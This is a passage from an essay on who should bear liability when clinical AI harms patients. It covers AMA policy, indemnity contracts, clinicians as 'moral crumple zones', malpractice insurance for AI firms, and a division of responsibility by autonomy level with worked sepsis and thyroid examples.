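At the end of October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published an issue brief on liability that gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct duties. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA objects to making physicians the safeguard against harm from systems whose design and introduction they mostly don't control. Tanner describes the underlying principle that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm, which is close to Calabresi's argument.

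The policy the association adopted in November goes further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that it calls for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that resulted.

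The demand about compulsory use is reasonable, because an organisation that takes away a doctor's choice has made the decision for her. Shielding doctors who use a program "as intended" is more doubtful. A careless doctor would remain liable if the intended use of a sepsis program includes examining the patient, but if it means only following the recommendation, the shield would remove a reason to examine the patient. The shield also doesn't give the patient anyone else to sue. Liability insurance pays only what a company legally owes, which may be nothing in a state whose courts do not treat software as a product. Lawmakers who protect the doctor would therefore need to make somebody else liable in the same law.

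The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. It also represents physicians, and in its comments on the federal government's 2025 AI action plan it supported limits on their liability for AI errors. Still, one of its examples is persuasive. A program may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way of checking what data it used.

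Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to find. They also have a financial reason. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most states the health-care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He said hospitals particularly fear that agents will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

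This explains much of the standoff between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control agents. Whoever chooses the model version, holds the logs and controls an agent's access to tools can prevent many of its failures. A hospital that wins this control should therefore expect to pay for more of those failures, while a company that keeps it has a weak case for leaving the liability with the hospital.

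AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid requirements for monitoring after sale that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Matching monitoring to risk makes sense for a well-understood product, but monitoring is often how anyone discovers the risk from unanticipated behaviour. If developers and hospitals each leave monitoring to the other, clinicians will end up doing it, though they see the fewest cases.

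### Contracts that move the cost

The parties may change who pays by contract, whatever rule a legislature chooses. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the hospital. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the whole $2 million. The patient receives the same amount, as long as the hospital can afford it, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to build the stopping rule.

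An indemnity clause in the other direction would strengthen that reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* treats indemnity as a useful tool and suggests that professional societies draft standard clauses, but accepts that the outcome depends on bargaining power. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework is more hostile to vendors' indemnification clauses. A sensible compromise would stop developers from passing on the cost of faults that only they can correct. Doctors and patients need that protection most, since neither usually helps negotiate the contract.

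A clause stating that the final decision rests with the physician may defeat the patient's claim against the developer before any court awards money, because it defines the decision as the physician's task. The clause is accurate at A1, where the physician makes the decision, but not at A3, where no physician does.

### Where the blame settles

By 2016 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish was using the term "moral crumple zone". She argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2024, Lawton and colleagues similarly warned in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could take on liability for systems they only partly control.

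American case law gives some support to this worry. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* cites several lines of cases from before clinical AI was common. Courts let malpractice claims go ahead against professionals who had relied on an intake form that did not cover the patient's complete history. They were generally reluctant to reduce a doctor's liability on the grounds that a drug company had given an inadequate warning, and many did not accept a technician's or manufacturer's error as an excuse for malpractice.

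An employer or insurer often pays the damages, so the doctor may lose little money. But American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database, which hospitals check before letting the doctor practise there. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, which warns that the added liability and emotional strain could lead to burnout and medical errors. If that is right, leaving the blame with clinicians would make patients less safe as well as being unfair.

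It is fairer to judge clinicians by whether they had the information, time and authority to refuse. Suppose a hospital gives one doctor 60 AI-prepared orders an hour to review. In a minute, she cannot open the record, check the latest blood results and think about the dose. If she approves a harmful order, the hospital should be held responsible for the pace it set.

### What insurance for an AI company changes

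Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, has taken out malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that this might be a sign that technology companies are accepting a share of the liability, and that Utah was considering shared liability.

The insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient who wins her case will be paid, since a young company may have little money of its own. It also gives an insurer a reason to watch what the system does. Sharkey argues, in work reviewed in Jotwell, that insurers can gather information about risks from many policyholders as they set premiums. An insurer might, for example, charge more to cover a drug that needs regular blood tests, or refuse to cover it unless the system sees the results.

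Setting the premium is difficult for behaviour that has not happened yet. After 1,250 renewals without a dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%. If one dangerous renewal in 100 led to an injury costing $500,000, the expected loss would be

$$0.0024\times 0.01\times \$500{,}000=\$12\ \text{per renewal}$$

The rate could also be close to zero, because the same clean record would fit that too. The insurer might respond with a high price, a low payout limit, or an exclusion for the unusual failures that worry patients most. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the company closed before an injury came to light, the patient's claim might come too late to be covered.

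### Dividing the burden by autonomy level

AMA policy already lists the level of automation among the factors that should determine how strictly regulators oversee medical AI. It is a useful guide to liability too, because it largely determines who still has a chance to stop a mistake. Calabresi's argument suggests a division like this one:

| Level | The clinician answers for | The hospital answers for | The developer answers for |
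|---|---|---|---|
| A0 and A1 | Missing what a competent examination would show | Choosing a system unsuited to its patients, or feeding it bad data | Avoidable faults in training, and weaknesses it did not disclose |
| A2 | The same, if she had a real chance to check the order | The same, and an approval process too fast for proper checks | The same, and errors in preparing the order |
| A3 | Tasks the hospital gave her, such as answering an alarm | The limits, alarms and staffing it chose | Harm from the system's own choices, with or without fault |
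| A4 | The same as at A3 | The same, and the decision to keep using the system | The same, including changes that the system makes to its own plan |

From A3 upwards, the developer would bear the burden of harm that nobody could have prevented. Below A3, a no-fault fund is more suitable because it is hard to separate the program's contribution to the harm from the doctor's.

Suppose the imaginary sepsis program used at A1 recommends a small dose of vasopressor with very little fluid, the doctor writes the order, and the patient dies. If the program learned its preference from badly averaged records, the developer should pay, since it could have corrected the fault for every hospital. If the hospital's system failed to pass on the latest blood results, the hospital should pay. If the patient was plainly short of fluid and the doctor never examined her, he should answer for that. If he examined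 her carefully and specialists would still have disagreed about the dose, the fund should compensate the family and he should owe nothing.

That result conflicts with Abràmoff and colleagues, who would leave the physician fully liable for any AI that only assists. It also conflicts with the broad reading of the AMA's shield, under which a doctor who never examined the patient could escape liability. An investigation would still have to establish which version of events is true, and some families would wait a long time for the outcome. A fund could pay them first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

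The Utah service at A3 is simpler, because Doctronic is both developer and deployer. Suppose it renews a levothyroxine prescription at a dose that has become too high, and the patient develops an irregular heartbeat. The cheapest precaution was probably to require a recent thyroid test. Only the company or the state could have required one for every patient. Holding the pharmacist responsible would create another crumple zone, because the pharmacist had no blood result to compare the dose with.

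Suppose the company did require the test, the result was normal, and the system doubled the dose because of a quirk that no reasonable testing would have found. Under negligence law, the patient would probably lose. Under the division above, the company would pay, because it earns money from every renewal, can spread the loss across all of them, and can suspend the service while it looks for the cause. Utah could waive its rules only if the company accepts that liability and carries insurance that would still cover old renewals if the company closed.
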